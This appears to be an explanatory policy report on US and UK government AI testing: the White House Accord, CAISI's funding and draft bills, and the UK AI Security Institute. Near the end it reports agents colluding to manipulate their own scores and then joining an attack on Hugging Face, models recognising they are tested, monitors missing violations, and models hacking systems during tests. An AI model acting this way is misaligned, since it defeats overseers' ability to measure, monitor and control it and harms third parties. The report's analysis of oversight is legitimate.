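Trump has preferred to let AI companies supervise themselves. On 29 September, the day of the renaming order, he and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the executives as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk of xAI. Later White House statements list Musk's company as SpaceX.

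The document is two pages long, including a page of signatures. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The document creates no legal duties, although it says Congress or regulators might eventually turn its measures into rules. Trump told reporters it was morally binding.

The list of signatories differs from the list of companies CAISI tests. Microsoft has a testing agreement with CAISI but did not sign the Accord. Meta and Nvidia signed it, but neither was among the five developers known to have agreements with CAISI in May.

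The Accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies and the Super Intelligence Force agreed on some. The table combines Mascellino's description of the commitments with the dates from *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

| Commitment in the Accord | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks | Roadmap by 31 December 2026; minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
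| An internal team that checks the controls and sees that problems are fixed | 31 December 2026 |
| An external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work | Hired by 31 December 2026; no date for finishing the work |
| An independent board committee that oversees the teams and auditors | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The controls should also stop models from hacking into systems in unintended ways, as several signatories' models had done during tests that year.

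The order of the deadlines is awkward. Companies must hire auditors a month before they need to have any minimum standards to audit against. Board committees are to review compliance by the day the standards are due, so a committee could hold its first review with standards that are a few days old and no auditor's report.

The reported terms don't make clear whether all six companies will share one set of standards or each write its own. If each writes its own, a company with low standards could get a better audit report than one with stricter standards.

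### What auditors can replace

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the Accord does not define who may carry out an audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire as its auditor the firm that helped design its controls, or exclude the biggest risks from the audit. Desai's firm sells AI audits and might gain business from stricter qualification rules, but the gap she describes is real. She wants auditors to disclose their commercial ties, state what they excluded and submit to independent quality review.

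A competent private auditor could take over much of the checking, and do some of it better than CAISI. It can interview staff, read incident logs and find out whether a filter the company describes in public was running. It can also return every few months, while a government unit may see a model for only a few weeks. Desai mentions a new service from the accountants' body AICPA and the certifier AIUC that combines an established audit of a company's controls with technical tests of AI agents, repeated every quarter.

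These audits would be narrower in scope than CAISI's tests. An auditor under the Accord assesses whether a company's controls work and reports to the company's board. The commitments Mascellino lists don't require anyone to publish the report or send it to the government. The company also chooses and pays the auditor. Developers do not pay CAISI, and it can warn other agencies about its results.

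Private auditors are least able to replace the government when a judgement requires classified information. Like developers, they normally cannot read intelligence files on weapons programmes. They also cannot determine whether a client's model passes the NSA's threshold for covered frontier models, because the benchmark is secret. The developer has to ask the government. Participants in the voluntary framework may do this while still working on a model, according to heise's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*.

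At the December meeting, the task force and the companies repeated the government's assessment that AI companies' recent discoveries about cryptography "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. An auditor could confirm that a company had reported its discovery and secured the details. To judge the threat, it would also need to know which sensitive systems rely on the weak cryptographic methods and what foreign intelligence services can already do.

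Security clearances could narrow this gap, since defence contractors already employ people who hold them. But the government would have to sponsor the auditors and decide what to show them. Cleared auditors could tell their client little about the reasons for a bad result, so the client would find it hard to fix the problem or contest the finding.

In July, after the government lifted the controls on Anthropic's models, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a stronger form of self-regulation, an industry-led standards body modelled on FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers. A government regulator supervises FINRA, which can fine and expel its members. The Accord has no equivalent powers.

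### CAISI and the January standards

Neither Stan's list of deadlines nor the White House wording in The Jerusalem Post gives CAISI a role in writing the minimum standards, approving the auditors or checking the results. The named government attendees on 3 December were Kratsios and three task force members, Ferguson, Michael and Kupor. If Kratsios helps manage CAISI, its staff may be advising through him, but there are no reports of this.

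The companies could still use CAISI's published work. Its October joint guidance with the NSA and CISA covers control incidents, which are similar to what companies are meant to prevent under the Accord. If all six companies used this guidance, their auditors could check against the same text.

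## Bills in Congress to fund the US centre and give it a legal basis

Congress did not create CAISI, so Lutnick could rename it in 2025 without a congressional vote. For the same reason, no statute on the centre prevented the White House from telling it to stop publishing in 2026, as it reportedly did.

Members of both parties want to fund the centre and give it a legal basis. MeriTalk traces the idea to a bipartisan task force in the previous Congress, co-led by Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California. By summer 2026 several bills had a section on the centre, including a Senate bill, S. 3952, and the Democrat Ted Lieu's *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026). Obernolte introduced the AI Security and Innovation Act on 18 June, and the House Science Committee approved it a week later, 29 to 0.

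### What a statute would change

The table applies the U.S. Congress's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), as drafted two days before its introduction, to what happened to the centre in 2025 and 2026.

| Event | Position under the bill |
|---|---|
| Lutnick changes the name and mission | Congress sets both, so he would need a new law |
| The White House removes a director within days | Still possible, since the Commerce Secretary appoints the director, who has no fixed term |
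| Officials halt published assessments | Still possible, since the director "may" publish but doesn't have to |
| Officials decide to withdraw Fable 5, reportedly without the centre's director | The director must be included in White House interagency processes on AI policy |
| The head of NIST doubles as acting director | Still possible, since the only deadline is for the first appointment |
| Senior staff move to the White House | No provision |

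The seat in interagency talks may be the most valuable of these provisions. But the decision on Fable 5 came out of about a day of phone calls, and officials could deny that such calls count as an "interagency process". The director could also send assessments to the National Security Council and the White House science office without going through the Commerce Secretary.

The bill could help developers keep results private, because CAISI could not publish information that a developer had provided unless the developer agreed. A score that CAISI measured itself is probably not information "provided" by the developer, but a company could argue that it is when the score depends on special access to an unreleased model. The same clause would bar any government from using a developer's information to regulate the related activity. That would encourage companies to be frank with testers, but would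 make it harder to act on what the testers learn.

The centre would also have 180 days to publish a definition of a "covered frontier system". Developers could then check whether the centre's definition covers a model, which they cannot do with the threshold under Executive Order 14409 because it is classified.

According to the House Science Committee's record, members also told the centre to develop standards for AI agents and to assess trends in AI systems that do AI research by themselves. This restores part of the work on "system autonomy" that Lutnick had left out of the 2025 mission.

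The bill creates no regulatory powers, and the whole section expires five years after it becomes law. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that the centre could do much the same work as now, but slightly more of it and slightly better. A permanent legal basis might also help the centre recruit, since good candidates may hesitate to join a unit that a minister can close.

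### $10 million or $15 million

FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that Congress gave the centre $10 million for fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years. The 2026 figure is a maximum. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce, Justice and Science Bill* quotes the notes to the spending law, which provide "up to" $10 million for the centre but "no less than" $55 million for NIST's AI research.

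The centre also has a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund that pays for agencies' technology projects. The government announced the award in July 2024, in GSA's *Technology Modernization Fund announces investments in nuclear safety and AI governance* (2024). Transformer spreads the loan over two years and adds half of it to the appropriation:

$10 million + ($10 million ÷ 2) = $15 million a year

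The loan explains why comparisons with Britain differ. Transformer writes that UK AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding, while the Associated Press story carried by ABC News puts CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of the British one. A British budget of $85 million, for example, would be 5.7 times CAISI's $15 million with the loan and 8.5 times its $10 million without it. One-sixth is the fairer figure while the loan lasts, and one-eighth is closer to the funding the centre can count on afterwards.

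Obernolte's bill authorises $20 million a year, which is double the centre's appropriation but only a third more than the centre has with the loan included.

### What about 30 people can cover

CAISI has roughly 30 staff, according to Gold. They manage agreements with five large American developers, test Chinese models, write guidance and chair the TRAINS taskforce. If 20 of them were testers, divided equally between cyberattacks, biology, chemistry and safeguards, each subject would have five people. If the five developers each released three major models a year and the centre also tested five Chinese ones, each team would have about two and a half weeks per model, with no time left to write new tests.

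Other agencies and outside partners such as Scale do some of the work, so the centre's position is a little better than that. But it still has to choose what to cover, which may be one reason its report on DeepSeek V4 Pro left out safeguards and its report on GLM-5.2 left out cost.

The centre needs experienced staff as well as more computing power. UK AISI estimates that a long cyberattack run with Opus 4.6 costs $85, so a thousand runs would cost $85,000, probably less than employing one experienced tester for a year. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress in July that the centre "can certainly benefit from more resources" and that the people it needs could easily earn more in industry. The bill would let the centre pay up to 15 technical experts as much as the vice president's salary.

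The three senior officials whom the administration reportedly planned to move to the White House would make up about a tenth of a staff this size.

### The ceiling on the increase

Congress normally funds a programme in two steps. It authorises an amount in one law, then provides the money in an annual appropriations law, often less than the amount authorised. Passing Obernolte's bill would complete only the first step.

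Obernolte himself called $20 million "insufficient", according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). At the committee's 25 June session, he offered one amendment to raise the figure to $100 million and another to remove the cap on experts, then withdrew both. He explained that nobody could yet know how much the centre needed.

Transformer's sources gave a more technical reason, a House procedural rule that bars a bill from allocating an agency more than a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee. The centre's ceiling was $20 million. Transformer says the rule stopped the amendments before anyone formally introduced them. That is probably wrong, because the committee's record shows that Obernolte did offer them, but the rule would explain why he gave up. The Republican chairman said in his *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full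 Committee Markup* that funding should perhaps be higher than the amendments proposed. He also warned against anything that might "undermine future progress on the bill", which makes sense if a larger sum would have broken the rule.

The committee's senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, said she would have supported the $100 million. She withdrew her own amendment on appropriations and repaying loans, presumably the one from the Technology Modernization Fund.

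The second step looked no easier. The House spending bill for fiscal 2027 would give NIST's research account $725 million, a cut of $119 million, according to House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Summary*. Scott Franklin, a Republican supporter of the centre, said in June that he had been working to secure extra money for it in the same process (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026)). Even if he succeeds, a cut to the rest of NIST may affect the centre, which is part of the agency.

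### Three proposals for testing

On 4 June, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, had published a much more ambitious 269-page draft, the Great American AI Act. It would move the centre out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department, and give it $100 million a year. In October, Politico published a third draft bill, a confidential one that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress.

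| | AI Security and Innovation Act | Great American AI Act (draft) | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money for the centre | $20 million a year, 2027–2032 | $100 million a year, 2027–2029, plus fees | Not reported |
| Who tests | The centre | Developers assess their own models and licensed auditors check them; the centre also evaluates | Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department |
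| Compulsory or not | Voluntary | Audits compulsory for developers with revenue above $500 million | Periodic evaluations, apparently compulsory |
| What the public sees | Standards, and test results if the director chooses | Developers' safety frameworks and model reports, with redactions | Not reported in detail |
| Who can block a release | Nobody who can't already | A court, if a developer breaks the rules | A federal judge, if the risk is imminent and very large |
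| State AI laws | Unchanged | Overrides those aimed at model development for three years | Overrides some on disclosure and incident reporting |

Under the Great American AI Act, large developers would have to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and follow what they published. They could be fined up to $1 million a day for violations, and federal and state attorneys general could seek injunctions, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*. Developers would have to report serious incidents to the centre within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life was in immediate danger.

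Each of these developers would also have to hire an auditor licensed by the centre. The White House Accord sets no such qualification for auditors. The centre could revoke a licence if an auditor lost its independence or used obsolete methods, and the auditor would report to the centre as well as to its client. But Transformer points out that companies would not have to follow their auditors' recommendations. Auditors would also be immune from claims for losses caused by models they had audited, so their main incentive to be careful would have to be the threat of losing their licence.

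The draft would change CAISI from a unit that mainly tests models into one that mainly supervises private testers. That could let a small staff cover much more testing, but the centre would be less able to check the private testers' work unless it kept enough people who could run the tests themselves.

Anthropic's draft also relies on private evaluators. Developers could pay them as long as payment did not depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The evaluators would have to register but would not need a licence. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of the end of the assessment, so one who found it in the first week of a two-month assessment could apparently wait until the assessment was over to report it.

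The government could then block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. A federal judge, not an agency, would decide, according to *Anthropic wrote its own AI safety bill* (BagheeraAltered, 2026).

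Anthropic said the bill represented the framework it had published in June. But that framework also covered the risk of AI speeding up AI development, according to Quartz (2026), and would have let the government delay deployments as well as block them. The reported test for blocking a model doesn't mention that risk.

Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the bill might make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it is today. To withdraw Fable 5 under such a law, the Commerce Department would have had to show a judge a specific and imminent catastrophe, and a bypass that eight other models could match would not have been enough. Anthropic has an obvious interest in such a test because it is subject to such orders, but the test is also a reasonable protection against a government acting on a rumour. The word "imminent" is the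 weak point, since an open-weight model might do its harm months after its release, when a judge could no longer prevent it.

How much the bill would restrict the government also depends on whether officials could still use export controls instead. If they could, a minister who wanted to act quickly would probably use them again rather than go to the judge.

Safety advocates were "viscerally angry" about the draft, and Anthropic promised to revise it (Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Hashim considered the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, another bill from Obernolte and Trahan. Senate negotiators were also working on a stricter bill. Their September draft would impose a legal duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models (Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

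### The dispute over state laws

Preemption, or overriding state law, has caused more trouble than anything in these bills about the centre. Supporters of the Great American AI Act say developers cannot work under fifty sets of rules. The Act would override state laws for three years, but only those that specifically target the development of AI models. States could still regulate the use of AI and apply their general laws to it. State attorneys general could also help enforce the federal rules and ask to see the audits.

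Members of both parties opposed the draft. Transformer reports that most Democrats found the override too broad, which left the draft with almost no chance of passing in that Congress. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican, called federal preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. A safety group complained that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). For some critics, then, states would be giving up their own laws in exchange for weak federal ones.

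The centre's authority would also end three years after the draft became law, according to Roll Call. States could then regulate model development again, but unless Congress renewed the centre, it would no longer be supervising the auditors.

Anthropic argued in June for a "surgical" override, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. The wording of Anthropic's October draft divided Democrats, and the company conceded that it was not precise enough.

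The AI Security and Innovation Act has no such clause, and no member of the committee voted against it. This is good evidence that the centre itself does not divide Congress. It also leaves the sponsors with a tactical problem, since adding a popular bill on the centre to a larger package could help the package pass but could also cause the bill to fail.

### Where to put the unit

NIST is the easiest agency to defend as the centre's home because it lacks power over developers. That would become a drawback if the centre started licensing auditors, since revoking a licence is a kind of enforcement that NIST has little experience with.

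A separate agency elsewhere in the Commerce Department would suit that job better, but it would still answer to a secretary whose main task is to promote American business. The bureau that issued the export controls on Anthropic is also in that department, and companies might be less open with testers whose colleagues could shut down a product.

Some lawmakers have considered the Energy Department, according to Transformer's sources. It has secure laboratories and long experience with classified weapons work. But it also has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, so it would have to judge its own business partners.

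Officials told Gold that the defence department has the NSA's knowledge of cyberattacks, but that the NSA's secrecy rules would complicate the work. Some of them thought only CAISI had the right staff. The department is also a large customer of AI companies, and it spent much of 2026 in court with Anthropic over the supply-chain label it had given the company. A federal court ordered the department to remove the label in August. Anthropic would have had good reason to doubt that the department's testers were neutral. The State Department, another candidate, has diplomatic expertise but much less technical capacity.

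An independent agency would be furthest from any one minister's interests, but 30 people with $15 million would struggle to run their own legal, personnel and security offices. Independence only makes sense with something like the $100 million budget. In September, Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar proposed a larger body, a Department of Artificial Intelligence, in a bill that would also ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI (ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026)).

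Obernolte's bill leaves the question of where the centre should sit to a study that the Commerce Secretary "may" carry out but does not have to. The study would compare only locations within the Commerce Department, so it would not help Congress consider Energy or defence. Moving the centre would not solve the main problem of 2026, because White House officials can give instructions to any department. A duty to publish would help more, but neither of Obernolte's proposals would impose one on the centre.

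### The August inquiries and the new Congress

In August 2026 Ro Khanna, a Democratic representative from California, wrote to Lutnick to ask why CAISI had no permanent director, Gold reported. According to the Associated Press, Congress also began asking that month why the centre had stopped publishing certain reports. The AP named no members, so it may have been referring to Khanna's letter or to a separate inquiry. Senator Budd had raised publication with the White House in June. The press has not reported a reply from Lutnick, who has no legal duty to answer a single member's letter, though a committee can issue a subpoena.

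Democrats won both houses in the November elections and take control in January 2027, when committees will get new leaders. Bills that have not passed by then lapse, and their sponsors have to introduce them again. The AI Security and Innovation Act had cleared its committee but does not appear to have had a vote in the full House. Obernolte and Trahan had released the Great American AI Act only as a draft for comment, and no member had publicly adopted Anthropic's proposed text.

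The centre's supporters have some reason for optimism. Lofgren, who would normally be next in line to chair the Science Committee, favours the larger budget. Brad Carson, a former congressman who leads a political group that supports AI safety, predicted in late August that Congress would pass major AI legislation within eight months. The new majority would still need Trump's signature, or two-thirds of each house to override his veto. Kratsios has endorsed more money for the centre, but the White House has not said whether it would accept a law that made the centre's director more independent of it.

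## Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain's testing unit grew out of a 2023 meeting at 10 Downing Street between the Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak recalled that the pace of AI development surprised even them, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). That year his government set up a £100 million AI taskforce led by the technology investor Ian Hogarth. At a summit at Bletchley Park in November, Sunak announced that a permanent AI Safety Institute would take over the taskforce's work.

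The institute has since operated under two Labour prime ministers, Keir Starmer and Andy Burnham. It took on a narrower security mandate in February 2025, four months before Lutnick rewrote the American centre's mission, and continued to publish afterwards.

### Ministry, money and staff

The AI Security Institute is a directorate of the science ministry, according to its website. Like CAISI, it has no statute of its own, so a minister can change its name and priorities by announcement. Since September 2026, some of the main announcements about the institute have come from the Cabinet Office, which coordinates government for the Prime Minister. This suggests that the institute has moved closer to the centre of government.

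The institute has reported an annual budget of £66 million. At $1.30 to the pound, that is about $86 million, nearly six times CAISI's funding even with the temporary loan included. The institute may receive more. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, lists £500 million from the latest Budget for frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences, and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, but does not give the institute's share.

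The institute has about 200 staff, roughly half of them technical experts, according to Rosa Del Mar's *Uk Aisi Institutional Capacity And Operating Model* (2026), a newsletter's summary of an interview with the institute's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving. CAISI has about 30 staff in all, but the British institute's staff cover more kinds of work, including diplomacy and grants to outside researchers.

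Until the end of September 2026, Jade Leung was both the institute's chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's adviser on AI, so test results could reach the top of government quickly. She left both full-time jobs for personal reasons and became the institute's vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). The government had not yet chosen a new adviser. Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell run the institute as directors.

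### From "Safety" to "Security"

Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced the new name on 14 February 2025, during the Munich Security Conference. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. A new team on criminal misuse would work with the Home Office (the interior ministry), and the institute would cooperate more closely with the defence ministry's laboratory.

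Kyle also said that the institute's work would not change. That was hard to reconcile with the rest of the announcement, because "societal impacts" had been one of the institute's original priorities. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how technology affects society, feared that nobody in government would examine the harms the unit would no longer study. Others saw the change as a concession to Washington, because Vance had attacked AI regulation in Paris days earlier.

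The institute's later work supports some of these fears. The summary of technical research on its website lists risks to national security and public safety, along with safeguards, alignment and control, but doesn't mention discrimination. The institute's tests are little help to someone wrongly refused a loan or a job by an automated system.

The institute kept a research programme on "human influence", despite fears that it would work only on weapons and hacking. In June 2026 it released RealityTest, which measures whether AI systems disclose that they are AI when a user asks. The test covers text and speech in five languages. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* also covers emotional reliance on AI, and includes a survey in which about a third of British adults said they had used AI for emotional support or company in the previous year. These subjects have some connection with security,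 but a unit concerned only with spies and terrorists would probably not have chosen them.

### Two evaluations

In April 2026 the institute tested the hacking skills of Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The model succeeded 73% of the time on the institute's expert-level security puzzles, which no model could solve a year earlier. The institute also tested it on "The Last Ones", the simulated company network with a 32-step attack. Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of ten attempts, which no earlier model had done. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next-best model.

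The model completed the attack in three of ten attempts, which shows that it can do so but gives only a rough estimate of how reliably. The 95% interval for the true success rate runs from about 7% to 65%. The average number of steps is more useful for comparing models because every attempt contributes to it, including the failures.

The institute had also tested an early version of Mythos Preview. When it published new results, the blogger thezvi noted in *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance* that the final version was substantially more capable. A minister who relied on the first report would have underestimated the model, although the testers had correctly measured the version Anthropic gave them.

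Because single tests go out of date so quickly, the institute also tracks the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete by themselves, usually measured by the time a human expert would need. This length had been doubling every eight months, but by February 2026 it was doubling in under five, and the strongest models since then have improved faster still, according to *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026). In a year, a model that can do one-hour tasks today would be able to do tasks of nearly three hours at the slower rate and more than five hours at the faster one.

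The other evaluation is the persuasion study, which appeared in *Science* in December 2025. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, from the institute and several universities, ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults, using 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement, discussed it with a model that tried to change their mind, and rated their agreement again. The researchers compared these participants with control groups.

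How the developer had trained a model and what instructions it received affected its persuasiveness more than its size or its tailoring of arguments to people's personal details, which had been the popular worries. Extra training for persuasion raised a model's effect by as much as 51%, and instructions about how to argue raised it by as much as 27%. These are relative increases, so a model that had moved opinion by 10 points would move it by about 15 with the best training.

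The most persuasive approach was to fill the conversation with facts and evidence, or with claims that sounded factual. The researchers checked 466,769 claims and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

The participants were paid, and many voters would not choose to debate policy with a chatbot, so the experiments measure only what happens once someone is willing to talk. Still, this is a large public study of political influence by a unit that the government had said would not focus on freedom of speech. Its findings can also help regulators decide which models to examine, since a small model with the right training may be a bigger concern than a large one without it.

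### GCHQ and the results that stay private

The institute's closest partner on cyberattacks is the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises British organisations on defending their systems. The NCSC is part of GCHQ, Britain's signals-intelligence agency, which is roughly equivalent to the NSA. The institute has had links to GCHQ since it began as a taskforce in 2023, when GCHQ's director sat on its advisory board. Adam Beaumont, the institute's interim director in 2025, had been GCHQ's chief AI officer. The institute, GCHQ and the NCSC are partners in the Laboratory for AI Security Research, which the government announced in 2024.

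These links let the institute base its tests on what real attackers do. They also create the same conflict of interest that the NSA has in the United States, because GCHQ breaks into foreign systems as well as protecting British ones. But in Britain a civilian unit tests the models and intelligence staff advise it, whereas Trump's order put the NSA's director in charge of deciding which models count as dangerous.

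The institute does not publish everything it finds. It gives developers details of weaknesses so that they can fix them before release. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026), citing the science ministry's accounts, reports that the institute found dozens of these weaknesses. It never published its biology findings on o1. Its trends report, the first public assessment it made of how the whole field was moving, came after two years of testing, and until then only insiders could see the full pattern.

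The institute publishes its methods, summaries of results for some named models, and software. Other governments' institutes and independent evaluators, including some in the United States, use Inspect, its free program for running tests. In June 2026 the institute released more of its internal tools. Publishing software partly addresses a problem of private testing, because outsiders who cannot see a result can run similar tests on a public model.

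The institute has therefore combined links to an intelligence agency with regular publication for three years. This weakens the argument that CAISI had to stop publishing because its work touched on national security. It doesn't prove that every American result could have been published, since the British unit also withholds many results.

### Seventeen days without early access

The institute cannot require any company to give it a model, so it relies on voluntary cooperation. In September 2026 it learned that cooperation from American companies could depend on the White House.

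| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| Earlier in September | Anthropic releases Mythos 5.1 to some US organisations without giving it to the institute |
| 22 September | Anthropic launches Opus 5.5; OpenAI launches GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna; Trump and Burnham meet in New York |
| 24 September | Politico reports that the White House has asked both companies to withhold new models from the institute |
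| 25 September | A British official confirms the report to Bloomberg |
| 11 October | The Telegraph reports that the White House has reversed its request |
| 12 October | The British government says the institute is testing the latest models |

The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports the official reason, which was that the administration wanted to review new models first and make sure American systems were secure before partners saw them. An official told Politico that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out".

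That claim is hard to reconcile with the launch of Anthropic's Mythos 5 in June, when the system card already included the institute's findings on early versions. American officials may have tested those versions first, in which case only the enforcement was new.

Fixing American systems before a powerful model spreads makes some sense, but letting a few dozen specialists test the model under an agreement with the developer is a much smaller risk than releasing it to a bank's whole workforce. The request also had a disadvantage for the United States. The institute had found several vulnerabilities in both companies' models that summer, and an American hospital is safer if the developer learns about them before launch.

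The damage varied by model. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that the request covered the 22 September models, which were already on sale when Politico's story appeared. The institute could have bought access to those like anyone else, but only with their safeguards on and too late to influence the launch. Mythos 5.1 was a greater loss because Anthropic offered it only to selected American organisations, so there was no public version to test.

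The White House's request was not an order, but after the withdrawal of Fable 5 in June, Anthropic would have thought hard before refusing it.

The reversal, like the request, was informal. American developers could again share models early without running afoul of the administration, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), which carried Reuters' summary of the Telegraph story. Neither the White House nor the companies immediately commented. The reports mention no written guarantee, so the same office could repeat the request before the next launch. In May, the White House had been considering a vetting scheme modelled on Britain's, according to Semafor's *White House reportedly weighs vetting AI models* (2026).

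Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that the institute should rely less on privileged access. They want it to help build a British industry of private AI testers, with Inspect as the common tool, and to do more research on verification (checking developers' claims about how they built and tested a system). Both are reasonable uses of its staff but poor substitutes for early access. Testers need the strongest models to know whether their methods still work, and some of the institute's best people probably joined to see those models.

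### The measures of 12 October

The day after the Telegraph's story, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, set out a package of measures and confirmed that testing of the newest models was under way. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) describes them. They differ a good deal in how firm they are:

- The government will extend two pilots in which frontier AI has helped to find and fix more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities in its own systems.
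- The NCSC and the institute are working out how to respond to a major incident involving AI agents, which could spread faster than the emergencies governments usually plan for.
- The government will "explore" using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to protect hospitals and utilities from AI systems that escape human oversight.
- It will look at how organisations could identify and report near misses.
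- It promised details of its support for AI verification "in the coming months".

The first expands something that already works. The second gives the institute a role in emergencies as well as in testing. The others are mostly promises to consider action. A near-miss reporting system would be especially useful, because aviation has learned a great deal from accidents that almost happened. But its value would depend on whether AI developers had to report, or only the hospitals and utilities that use their products.

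None of the measures gave the institute a right to see a model. Narayan said that the government would "legislate wherever necessary", and told companies not to release systems whose risks they could not control. But on the same day the institute said in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers" and wanted to work with them to develop good practice that might later become formal standards. It also warned that risks were now appearing earlier, while companies were still developing their models.

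### The letter to the Prime Minister

Seven weeks later, that warning became a political issue. De Zoete and Burnikell wrote to Burnham on 29 November, and he read parts of their letter aloud to a parliamentary committee the next day. The AI Security Institute's four-page letter (2026) came out the same afternoon.

The directors told Burnham that companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They said it was highly uncertain how far this would go, including whether AI could eventually build more capable AI without human involvement, known as recursive self-improvement. Their main conclusion, according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), was that AI's capabilities might outpace people's ability to supervise and control it unless something changes, though they said they were highly uncertain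 about this too.

Ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a post on a German blog, gives the figures behind these statements.

| Subject | Figure | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Work by AI agents that an OpenAI researcher directs in one working day | Almost six eight-hour days, up from half a day in early 2026 | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's research and development led by AI | 26%, up from under 1% in February | Anthropic |
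| Speed at which models improve | About double the earlier rate | METR, from internal data |
| Test runs in which GPT-6.2 Astra recognised that it was being tested | 85% | UK AISI |

The first two figures come from companies that gain customers and investors by appearing to be ahead. Both figures also measure activity more than results. An agent can do six days' work that a good researcher would have skipped, and OpenAI's agents completed slightly under half of their multi-hour research tasks without human help. METR's estimate is better evidence of real acceleration because it is about the models the work produced.

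The institute reported that GPT-6.2 Astra recognised its tests in 85% of runs, even though the testers had tried to disguise them. The model didn't necessarily behave differently when it did, but a good result on a test of how a model tends to behave means less if the model knew it was being tested. Most of the institute's evidence on whether models behave well comes from such tests.

The letter also covers the people and software that are supposed to monitor AI at work. About 30,000 agents run at the same time on Anthropic's internal platform. Automated monitoring flags roughly 100,000 records of their work, and humans read about 50 of those. That could be enough if software reliably picks out the worst cases, but another result in the letter gives reason to doubt that it does. When GPT-6.2 Astra monitored another model, it missed 19% of known violations. It missed 51% when it could also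 read that model's written reasoning, perhaps because the reasoning contained plausible excuses.

One case had already caused harm outside a laboratory. In July about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, coordinated for five days to manipulate their own scores. About 700 of them then took part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face reported the break-in.

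Ai-monitor overstates the letter by reading it as the end of an illusion of control. The directors described a trend and a risk, and twice said how unsure they were. The blog argues more convincingly that companies use their best models internally for months before release, and may never release some of them, so a government that tests only at release will test the most important systems late or not at all.

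Burnham responded with four principles: humans must be able to control AI and step in; developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts must be able to check developers' work; and AI must serve good ends. He also created a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and offered the institute's expertise to other countries. The institute is to publish proposed international standards before the next G20 summit, in Miami. Britain holds the G20 presidency in 2027, and Burnham wants a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety.

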